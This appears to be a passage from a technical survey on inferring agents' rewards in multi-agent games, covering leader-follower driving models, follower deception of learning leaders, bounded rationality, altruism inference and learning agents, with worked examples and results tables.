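*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) treats a driver's role as an intention that can change during an encounter. A leader intends to go first and assumes the other car will yield. A follower picks the plan with the best worst case over everything the leader might do, which usually means giving way. Unlike in the standard model, the follower doesn't know the leader's plan, and both drivers can try to lead at once.

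The simulated human driver compares the other car's movements with those expected from a leader and from a follower, and updates the probability of each role by Bayes' rule. If the driver's own role clashes with the other car's more likely role, the driver switches roles with probability $p_a$. The autonomous car plans five seconds ahead and takes into account that its movements may make the driver switch. It accepts at most a 2% risk of getting too close.

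He and colleagues simulated an intersection 1,000 times for each case, randomizing the human-driven car's starting position and speed. In the first row of the table, the autonomous car used the simpler leader-follower model and started in the role opposite to the driver's. In the other rows, it used the planner.

| Driver's true $p_a$ | Value the car assumed | Car went first, driver starting as leader | Car went first, driver starting as follower |
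|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No planner | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Without the planner, the starting roles almost completely determined who went first. With the planner, the car usually got a driver who had started as the leader to give way. No case involved a collision or safety violation.

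Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch made little difference, probably because a reluctant driver gets several chances to switch. But underestimating it even slightly made the car stop trying to go first. The car accepts a risk of at most 2%, and assuming $p_a=0.95$ implies a 5% chance that the driver won't switch. He et al. attribute the sudden change to this limit. At an assumed value of 0.70, the car nearly always let the driver go first, even when the driver had started out intending to yield.

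The driver's reward function was the same in all these runs, but drivers who started as leaders went first every time against the simpler car and only 12% of the time against the planner with the correct $p_a$. An observer who assumed fixed roles could wrongly infer that the drivers differed in how much they wanted to get through quickly.

The simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the planner used to predict it, so the results don't show how often real drivers would give way. He and colleagues leave testing with people to future work.

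### Followers who have to learn the leader's policy

A leader may be committed to a policy that the follower can't see. For example, an autonomous car's software may fix how often the car stops for pedestrians, but a pedestrian can only estimate this from experience. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower who meets the same leader repeatedly and responds to how often the leader has taken each action so far.

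In the paper's main example, the car has the right of way and the pedestrian risks a fine for crossing without waiting. The first number in each cell is the car's reward.

| | Pedestrian: Wait | Pedestrian: Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Car: Stop | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car: Proceed | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

Suppose the car stops with probability $p$. Waiting earns the pedestrian $2p$ on average and crossing earns 1, so a pedestrian who knows $p$ waits whenever $p$ is above 1/2. The car should then stop just over half the time, which earns it almost 1 per encounter.

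This commitment works badly if the pedestrian has to learn it. At the second encounter, the pedestrian has seen the car only once. If the car stopped, the pedestrian expects it to stop again and waits, and the car earns about 1 on average. If the car proceeded, the pedestrian expects it to proceed again and crosses, and the car earns about −4, because half the time it has to make an emergency stop. The two cases are about equally likely, so the car's overall average is −1.5. For general $p$, this average is $(1-p)(10p-8)$. Its maximum is 0.1, at $p=0.9$.

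Karabag and colleagues call the leader's loss from the follower's ignorance the inferability gap. If the leader's payoffs span a range of 1 and the follower best responds to the observed frequencies, the total gap from the second encounter to encounter $K$ is at most

$$\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\nu}{d\,\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures how random the leader's policy is, and $d$ is the distance from that policy to the nearest one at which the follower would switch actions. For the car, $\nu$ equals $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, and for a leader who always does the same thing it is zero. The best commitment against a fully informed follower is often very close to a switching point, so $d$ is tiny and the follower needs many observations to tell which side of that point the leader's policy is on. Karabag and colleagues also give a game in which any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best has a gap of at least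 $\varepsilon$ until there have been on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ encounters.

The gap matters most when the players' interests partly overlap. In a zero-sum game, a leader who plays its equilibrium policy may gain from the follower's mistakes but cannot lose from them. If the players want almost the same thing, the leader can do nearly as well as possible with a single predictable action.

In 10,000 random games with partly aligned payoffs, predictable policies earned more on average over the first 45 encounters, after which the policies designed for a fully informed follower overtook them. The researchers then tested 24 people in a driving simulator. Each person met two autonomous cars at an intersection, 15 times each, and earned points according to the payoffs above. If the drivers had known the cars' policies, a car that stopped 60% of the time would have earned 0.8 per encounter,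 compared with 0.5 for one that stopped 75% and 0.2 for one that stopped 90%. In practice, the 60% car earned less than either of the others and averaged below zero, so even a car that always stopped would have done better.

The drivers' estimates mostly approached the true frequencies, but they started near 50% and moved more slowly than the observed frequencies did. The drivers also stopped more often than those frequencies justified. The leader's past frequencies are therefore a better model of what people expect than its true policy, but still not an accurate one.

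Both steps of leader-follower inference can go wrong if the observer assumes that the follower knows the policy. Suppose the car stops 60% of the time but proceeded at the first encounter, so the pedestrian crosses at the second. An observer who knows that getting across is worth 2 would reason that waiting was worth 1.2 and crossing at least as much, so the fine counts for at most 0.8, when it actually counts for 1. If the car instead stops 90% of the time to make itself predictable, the observer would conclude that the car is indifferent between stopping and proceeding when the pedestrian waits, because otherwise it would have moved closer to 50% or always stopped. In fact, the car gains 2 by proceeding.

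### Followers who mislead the leader

A follower who knows that the leader is learning may choose its actions to influence what the leader learns. In cooperative IRL, the human does this to help the robot. When interests conflict, the follower can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who consistently behave as if they had the payoffs of a different type of follower.

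*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to bargaining over a prize worth 1. The leader commits to a lottery that awards the prize to the leader with probability $x$ and to the follower otherwise. The follower can accept or refuse. If the follower refuses, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets an alternative worth $\alpha$.

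If $\alpha=0.1$, an honest follower accepts whenever its chance of winning is at least 10%. A leader who learns this keeps a 90% chance for itself, and the follower gets 0.1. But the follower could refuse every lottery that gives it less than a 90% chance. The leader would infer that $\alpha=0.9$ and offer a 90% chance, so the follower would get 0.9. More observations of the same kind wouldn't expose the deception, because a follower whose alternative really was worth 0.9 would behave the same way.

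Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always compute near-optimal fake payoffs in polynomial time. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, and the follower can respond however it likes, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does. The maximin payoff is zero in the bargaining example. A follower who lied inconsistently might get caught, because no payoffs would explain all its responses, but Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can bring about the same outcomes while lying consistently.

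Their analysis counts only the final outcome, but a deceptive follower loses reward while the leader is still learning. A follower who turns down a 50% chance of the prize gives up 0.5 for an alternative worth 0.1. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) use this loss to discourage deception. Their followers discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, so the leader can make lying less attractive by reacting slowly.

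Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and refusing the 50% lottery once would raise all later offers to 90%. By refusing, the follower loses 0.4 now and gains 0.4 in every later round, a gain with a discounted value of 3.6. If the leader waits 22 rounds before acting on any response, the discounted value falls to 0.39, so the follower does better to accept.

In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a delay of

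$$D=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

rounds ensures that the follower never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in the current round. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the delay is 70 rounds if $\gamma=0.9$ and 922 if $\gamma=0.99$. The method offers no protection against a follower who values the future as much as the present.

The leader must still allow for small lies. A follower who is nearly indifferent between two actions can choose either one without losing more than $\varepsilon$, so responses near a switching point are unreliable. In security games with $n$ targets, Haghtalab and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called Clinch. If the attacker chooses a target, Clinch concludes that the best defence protects that target at least as much as the current one does, minus a margin for lies. It then searches among the defences that remain. The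 number of attacks it needs to observe grows roughly in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the best earlier method. With suitable delays, the defender's total loss over $T$ rounds against a far-sighted attacker is of order

$$n\Big(\ln T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

This solution also requires the leader to commit to its learning rule in advance, and the follower to know that rule, including the delay. An outside observer who only has records of past play can't impose a delay, so they have to judge whether the follower had a reason to mislead the leader.

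### When fixed roles are reasonable

In many settings, the observer doesn't need to infer who leads. A shop posts a price before the customer decides whether to buy, and a tax authority can publish its audit rules before anyone files a return. Haghtalab and colleagues use both as standard examples of leading. In each case, the follower can read the leader's commitment before responding, and the leader can't revise it after seeing the response. If a customer buys at a posted price of 6, the observer can reasonably infer that the product is worth at least 6 to them. A customer who is one of thousands also has little reason to refuse a good price in the hope of lowering the next one.

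Experimenters can create the same conditions, as Sadigh and colleagues did by fixing the other cars' routes before they recorded their human driver.

Security is a less clear case. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) uses the leader-follower model partly because it's tractable and partly because it suits security, where researchers assume that attackers observe the defender's strategy. In its example, a ranger commits to a patrol strategy and poachers respond. The ranger's commitment may be real, but the poachers can't read it the way they could read a posted price. If they have to estimate the patrol frequencies by watching, they're in the same position as the pedestrian, and a poacher who returns often may also have a reason to mislead the ranger.

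## When the assumed strategies are wrong

An observer who has the roles right can still be wrong about how the agents choose. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 88% of the time, so the log-odds of picking it are about 2. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds equal the rationality parameter $\beta$ times the difference in payoff, so this behaviour fits a difference of 2 with $\beta=1$ or a difference of 0.5 with $\beta=4$. More observations would measure the 88% more precisely, but they would never show whether the agent is careless with a lot at stake or careful with little at stake.

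### Unknown rationality

Most methods for inferring rewards from noisy play take $\beta$ as given. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop this assumption for two-player zero-sum games in quantal response equilibrium (QRE). They start from the same linear equations as Liao and colleagues, where the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. If $\theta$ contains the weights, $X$ the average feature differences between actions and $y$ the log-odds, then

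$$\beta X\theta=y.$$

Their method, Blind-IGT, has three steps:

1. Estimate both players' policies from their action frequencies, and use them to build $X$ and $y$.
2. Solve for the product $\beta\theta$ by least squares.
3. Choose $\beta$ so that $\theta$ has a length (the square root of its summed squares) that the observer has fixed in advance.

In the earlier seeker and hider example, with $\beta=1$ and finds worth 3 in the cellar and 1 in the attic, the second step gives (3, 1), a vector of length 3.16. An observer who knows this length recovers the right payoffs and $\beta=1$, but one who sets the length to 1 infers payoffs of 0.95 and 0.32 and a $\beta$ of 3.16, which fit the behaviour equally well.

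The normalisation replaces one unknown number with another. This is useful if the observer knows the size of the stakes but not how carefully people play. Otherwise, only the ratio of the payoffs is reliable. Virk and colleagues confirmed this by running the method with assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length. The ratios between the weights stayed accurate, while the estimate of $1/\beta$ was wrong by the same factor as the length.

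Their main comparison used random games with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 observed rounds, a true $\beta$ of 0.5 and a true $\theta$ of length 1.

| Method | $\beta$ used | Error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-IGT | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Method that takes $\beta$ as given | 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Method that takes $\beta$ as given | 1 | 0.503 |
| Method that takes $\beta$ as given | 0.25 | 1.045 |

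The large errors are expected, because doubling $\beta$ halves the inferred payoffs, an error of 0.5 on a vector of length 1, and halving $\beta$ doubles them, an error of 1. Blind-IGT probably did slightly better than the method with the correct $\beta$ because it used the exact length of $\theta$ and the other method didn't.

Blind-IGT also assumes that both players have the same $\beta$. Suppose the seeker has $\beta=1$ but the hider is more careful, with $\beta=2$. The seeker then picks the cellar 43.5% of the time and the hider 18.5%. An observer who assumes a shared $\beta$ will infer that a find in the cellar is worth 3.5 times as much as one in the attic, instead of 3 times. More rounds of this game wouldn't reveal the mistake, because two equations with two unknowns always fit. The random games had 18 equations for five unknowns, so the same mistake would usually leave a misfit there,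 and more data would show that it wasn't sampling noise.

### Biases that aren't noise

Bergerson's 2021 review of multi-agent IRL separates noise, which is random, from biases and heuristics, which push choices in a consistent direction. The Boltzmann rule describes only noise. The review illustrates the difference with the Allais paradox, in which people face two choices:

- \$1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays \$5 million with probability 10%, \$1 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%;
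- an 11% chance of \$1 million, or a 10% chance of \$5 million.

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of \$5 million in the second. Let nothing be worth 0, \$1 million be worth 1 and \$5 million be worth $v$. If people maximise expected reward, taking the certain million requires $1\ge0.89+0.1v$, so $v$ is at most 1.1. Taking the chance of \$5 million in the second choice requires $0.1v\ge0.11$, so $v$ is at least 1.1. Only $v=1.1$ satisfies both conditions, and it would make people indifferent between the options in each choice.

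An observer who watched thousands of people make only the first choice would grow increasingly confident in the wrong conclusion, but seeing the second choice as well would reveal the problem. The same applies in games, because a partner who randomises turns each of an agent's actions into a gamble. If the partner's policy never changes, the observer sees how the agent responds to only one set of odds.

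One remedy is to model the bias explicitly. Bergerson's review describes single-agent methods that infer a person's preferences together with their short-sightedness or discounting of the future. Bergerson recommends trying this with several agents, but warns that modelling a specific bias incorrectly can distort the inferred rewards if the bias isn't constant.

### Limited depth of reasoning

Equilibrium also assumes that agents reason about each other without limit. Depth-of-reasoning models, also called level-k models, limit this reasoning to a finite number of steps. A level-0 agent doesn't think strategically, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 opponents, and a level-2 agent responds to level-1 opponents. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) points out that this replaces the circular reasoning of a Markov game with a finite series of optimisation problems. In the noisy version,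 quantal level-k, an agent of level $k$ follows the Boltzmann rule, valuing each action as if everyone else had level $k-1$.

The two-firm example from the previous section shows how this affects inference. The price is $12-q_1-q_2$ and neither firm has any costs. A level-0 firm ignores its rival and makes 6 units. A level-1 firm expects its rival to make 6, so it makes 3. A level-2 firm expects 3 and makes 4.5, and output at higher levels approaches the equilibrium of 4. The last column of the table gives the costs an observer would infer by assuming the firms are in equilibrium.

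| Levels of the firms | Outputs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 2 and 2 | (4.5, 4.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| 2 and 1 | (4.5, 3) | (0, 1.5) |

Two level-1 firms appear to have high costs because each greatly overestimates how much the other will produce, and so produces less itself. In the last row, firm 1's inferred cost is correct because firm 1 expected exactly what firm 2 did.

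Limited reasoning can also look like leadership. If firm 1 reasons at level 0 and firm 2 at level 1, the outputs are (6, 3), the same as when firm 1 leads. Watching the same market for longer can't tell these explanations apart, and neither can the growth in demand that distinguished leading from simultaneous choice. When the intercept rises from 12 to 18, firm 1 makes 3 more units and firm 2 makes 1.5 more under both explanations. A tax on firm 2 would tell them apart, because a leader would expect firm 2 to cut back and would increase its own output, while a level-0 firm would ignore the tax.

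Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer rewards and levels together in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*. Their algorithm computes the policies for every level under the current reward estimate, uses Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level from the recorded actions, and then adjusts the rewards to make those actions more probable. They applied it to recordings of real cars in a forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. One of the two baselines assigned level 1 to every driver. The second fixed leader and follower roles in advance and gave each driver the other driver's actual trajectory.

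| Method | Correct decisions about yielding | Average distance from real trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The assumption about how the drivers reasoned also changed the rewards inferred for them. With inferred levels, the driver with the right of way seemed to care mainly about progress and comfort. With everyone at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the estimates for the driver with the right of way fell into two clusters, one emphasising safety and the other progress, depending on where the optimisation started.

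Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the experiment shows only that inferred levels predict driving better on a small test set. Tian and colleagues also assume that a driver's level stays constant during an encounter, although drivers in their recordings sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start. In this setting, more recordings can help reveal a wrong level, because different levels often predict different trajectories.

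### Mistaken beliefs

Agents who have just met can also misjudge each other. Suppose a hunter in the Stag Hunt has a new partner who always hunts the stag, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the partner will do so. The hunter then values Stag at 0.3 and Hare at 0.9, and with $\beta=1$ chooses Hare 65% of the time. An observer who assumes that the hunter knows the partner's policy will infer that Hare is worth 0.6 more than Stag against a stag hunter, when Stag is actually worth 3 more.

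If the hunter never learns, more rounds with this partner will only confirm the wrong answer. If the hunter does learn, their choices will shift towards Stag over time. A fixed reward combined with correct beliefs can't explain this shift, so the order of the choices would reveal the error unless the observer pooled all the rounds.

*MA-UITD* gives beliefs an explicit place in the model. It assumes that an agent's reward for arriving in a state is a weighted sum of features, $\Phi(s)\cdot w_i$. Let $\bar\Psi_i(s,a)$ be the discounted total of future features that agent $i$ expects after taking action $a$, given its beliefs about the others. The agent then chooses according to

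$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\bar\Psi_i(s,a)\cdot w_i}.$$

Agent $i$'s preferences are in $w_i$, and its beliefs about the other agents affect only $\bar\Psi_i$. If each agent believes the others will follow their actual policies, the result is a QRE. If each agent believes the others reason one level less deeply than it does, the result is the quantal level-k model.

The algorithm alternates between adjusting $\bar\Psi_i$ and $w_i$ so that recorded actions score higher than sampled alternatives, and adjusting the features so that the expected totals are consistent from one time step to the next. It works from fixed recordings, without a simulator, which helps in animal studies, where researchers can't test how a different policy would have turned out.

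The current version, however, sets beliefs equal to the others' observed behaviour, so it would make the same mistake as the observer in the Stag Hunt example. The simulated tests, which used between 500 and 4,000 episodes per task, don't measure how much this matters, because their demonstrators had trained together. With continuous actions, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 in a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, but only 0.34 for the adversary in a pushing game.

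In the mouse data, followers valued closeness more than leaders did ($p=0.026$ at a short distance), but a follower that stayed close because it couldn't predict where the leader would go next might produce the same result. The researchers leave larger groups to future work. They look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and don't claim to recover the true ones.

### Fixed plans and reactions

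An observer also has to make an assumption about what the agents can see while they act. In the open-loop equilibria described earlier, each agent fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent sees the current state at every step and follows a rule for responding to it. *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (2023) notes that both lead to the same path for a single agent without random disturbances. With several agents the paths can differ, because an agent can influence others by changing the state they react to.

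Suppose two cars are side by side, 3 metres from a target lane. The guide wants the other car, the follower, to end up in that lane, and the follower wants to stay close to the guide. The guide moves $m$ metres towards the lane, and the follower then covers half the gap between them. If the guide's cost is

$$2\,(3-m/2)^2+m^2,$$

where the first term is for the follower's remaining distance and the second for the guide's own movement, its best choice is to move 2 metres.

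Under open-loop play, the guide could not influence the follower and would stay where it was. An observer who assumes open-loop play therefore has to conclude that the guide moved because it wants to be in the lane, not because it wants to guide the other car. A driver with the cost $2(3-m)^2+m^2$, which depends only on the driver's own position, would also move exactly 2 metres. But this driver would still change lanes if the follower stopped paying attention, and the real guide would not.

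More recordings won't reveal the error if the cars always start side by side, because both explanations predict that the guide covers two thirds of the distance. But if the follower starts in the target lane and the guide starts 3 metres away, the real guide would move only 1 metre, while the mistaken explanation predicts 2.

*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer version of this situation, in which a guide steered a follower towards a lane over 40 time steps. The guide's true cost had a weight of 8 on the follower's distance from the lane and 0 on the guide's own distance. In the harder setting, the observer saw noisy positions and headings but no speeds, and saw nothing for nine steps in the middle.

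The algorithm starts with a guess about the costs and the starting state, approximates the game around its current solution by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and solves that game for a feedback equilibrium. It then adjusts the guess to bring the predicted path closer to the data, and repeats. In tests on data with ten levels of noise, its predicted paths were closer to the true ones than those of an open-loop method, including from starting positions that weren't in the data. It also did better in a game with three vehicles. All the demonstrations came from feedback play, so the experiments measure the harm of wrongly assuming open-loop play but not the harm of wrongly assuming feedback play.

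Even when the assumed strategies are right, more than one set of costs may explain the agents' behavior. Li and colleagues prove that in some feedback games, different costs produce the same paths from every starting state, and that fixing the scale of the costs doesn't remove this ambiguity. In an experiment Bergerson describes, which used a simulated two-person balancing game, inference from both open-loop and feedback equilibria deteriorated when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels. Inference from cooperative play was more robust to noise.

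The choice between open-loop and feedback play doesn't always matter. In two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the open-loop and feedback equilibria lead to the same path if each is unique, according to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025). Real agents may fit neither description. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats open-loop and feedback play as the two ends of a range, and a driver who checks the mirror every few seconds would be somewhere in between.

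### Concern for others

An agent may act for someone else's benefit. Suppose a cook can serve a dish, which is worth 1 to the cook, or pass an ingredient to a colleague, which is worth 2 to the colleague. The cook follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ and does each half the time. If the cook gets a reward of $r$ from the act of passing and weights the colleague's reward by $\lambda$, then $r+2\lambda=1$. The cook may enjoy passing things ($r=1$, $\lambda=0$) or care about the colleague ($r=0$, $\lambda=0.5$). Observing more shifts with the same colleague can't show which is true.

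Observing the cook with a different colleague can determine both $r$ and $\lambda$. If the ingredient is worth 6 to this colleague and the cook passes it 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and $r+6\lambda=3$. Combined with the earlier equation, this gives $r=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea for Markov games with groups of $n$ agents. They model agent $i$'s reward in group $g$ as

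$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ its altruism. A selfish agent has $\lambda_i=0$, and one that wants to harm others has a negative $\lambda_i$.

Their main theorem concerns $n+1$ agents in quantal response equilibrium. Suppose the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the other members' behaviour differs enough between the groups to satisfy a rank condition like the one for watching one player against two opponents. The data then determine every $\lambda_i$ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. The theorem also requires the other agents to prefer some outcomes to others, though this isn't among its stated conditions. If the cook's colleagues are indifferent to every outcome, caring about them doesn't change the cook's behaviour.

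Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. The direct method computes how probable the demonstrations would be in the QRE for each candidate reward. The policy-first method avoids computing equilibria. It estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response. They tested both methods in random three-player games with 512 states, with players drawn from a pool of four agents. Every method received 200 trajectories, either all from one group or split among four groups. The errors below are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

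| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The total amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from the variety of groups. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, perhaps because the demonstrations came from exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes. It was less reliable in four-player games.

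In a second experiment, three simulated chefs, who were selfish or slightly hostile, worked in pairs in a version of Overcooked. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards and used them to train an AI partner that gave a chosen weight to its colleague's reward. With demonstrations from all three pairs, the policy-first method produced partners that behaved much as they would have with the true rewards, across a wide range of weights. With MAMQL's rewards, giving the colleague more weight didn't make the colleague better off and sometimes made things worse.

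The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The cook's behaviour would also fit $r=1$ with a weight of 0 on the first colleague and 1/3 on the second. More shifts with the same two colleagues could not reveal such favouritism, but data from more groups could, because a single $\lambda$ would then have to fit more equations.

### Agents that are still learning

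All the methods so far in this section assume that the agents' policies are settled, but agents often start out knowing little about their payoffs. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and an agent with $\beta=2$ begins with no preference. After each round, it moves its estimate of the difference 10% of the way towards the truth. An observer who pooled its next ten choices and treated them as equilibrium play would infer a difference of about 0.4. Recording the same ten choices from many such agents would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Longer recordings would reduce the error, since the agent eventually learns the true difference, but a trend in the choices would reveal the error sooner.

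An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, use this learning as evidence. Their method infers a shared rule, such as a platform's hidden bonus scheme, that turns everyone's actions into payoffs. It assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action and updates it by

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\alpha\,u_i\big(\cdot,a_{-i}(t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $u_i$ lists what the agent would have earned from each of its actions, given what the others did. The agent then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with occasional random exploration. The method fits the payoff rule as follows:

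1. Start with a candidate rule, usually a neural network.
2. For every round, use it to compute what each agent would have earned from each possible action.
3. Update the agents' scores with these payoffs and compute the probability of their next actions.
4. Change the rule to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat.

Learning agents can reveal more than agents in equilibrium, because they respond to what others have just done. Suppose a hunter with $\beta=1$ responds only to the partner's last action. The hunter's log-odds of choosing Stag are 3 after the partner hunted the stag and −1 after the partner hunted a hare, so the observer can infer each of the hunter's two payoff differences. If the hunter were in a QRE instead, the observer could infer only an average of the two.

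An and Du prove the general version of this result for agents that respond directly to the others' actions, a simpler rule than the full learning rule. An agent's choices reveal the differences between the payoffs of its own actions for each combination of the others' actions that occurs in the data. As in equilibrium play, they don't reveal how much the agent benefits from what the others do, or the scale of the differences if $\beta$ is unknown.

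In simulations with four agents and five actions each, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that fitted a separate payoff for every joint action. In games with congestion tolls or subsidies for a public good, a model given the correct payoff formula did best, and DIML, which wasn't given the formula, came fairly close. With up to 300 agents, DIML still recovered payoff differences well, but its predictions of the agents' joint behaviour got worse as the number of agents grew.

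A version of DIML with the wrong learning parameters, such as a wrong $\beta$, did much worse in these comparisons, especially when predicting how agents with new parameters would behave. If only $\beta$ is wrong, inferring payoffs of the wrong size can cancel the error exactly, so more trajectories of the same kind won't reveal it. A wrong learning rate is easier to detect, because the predicted choices change faster or more slowly than the agents' actual choices. This requires recordings from before the agents settle down, since agents with different learning rates can end up behaving almost identically.
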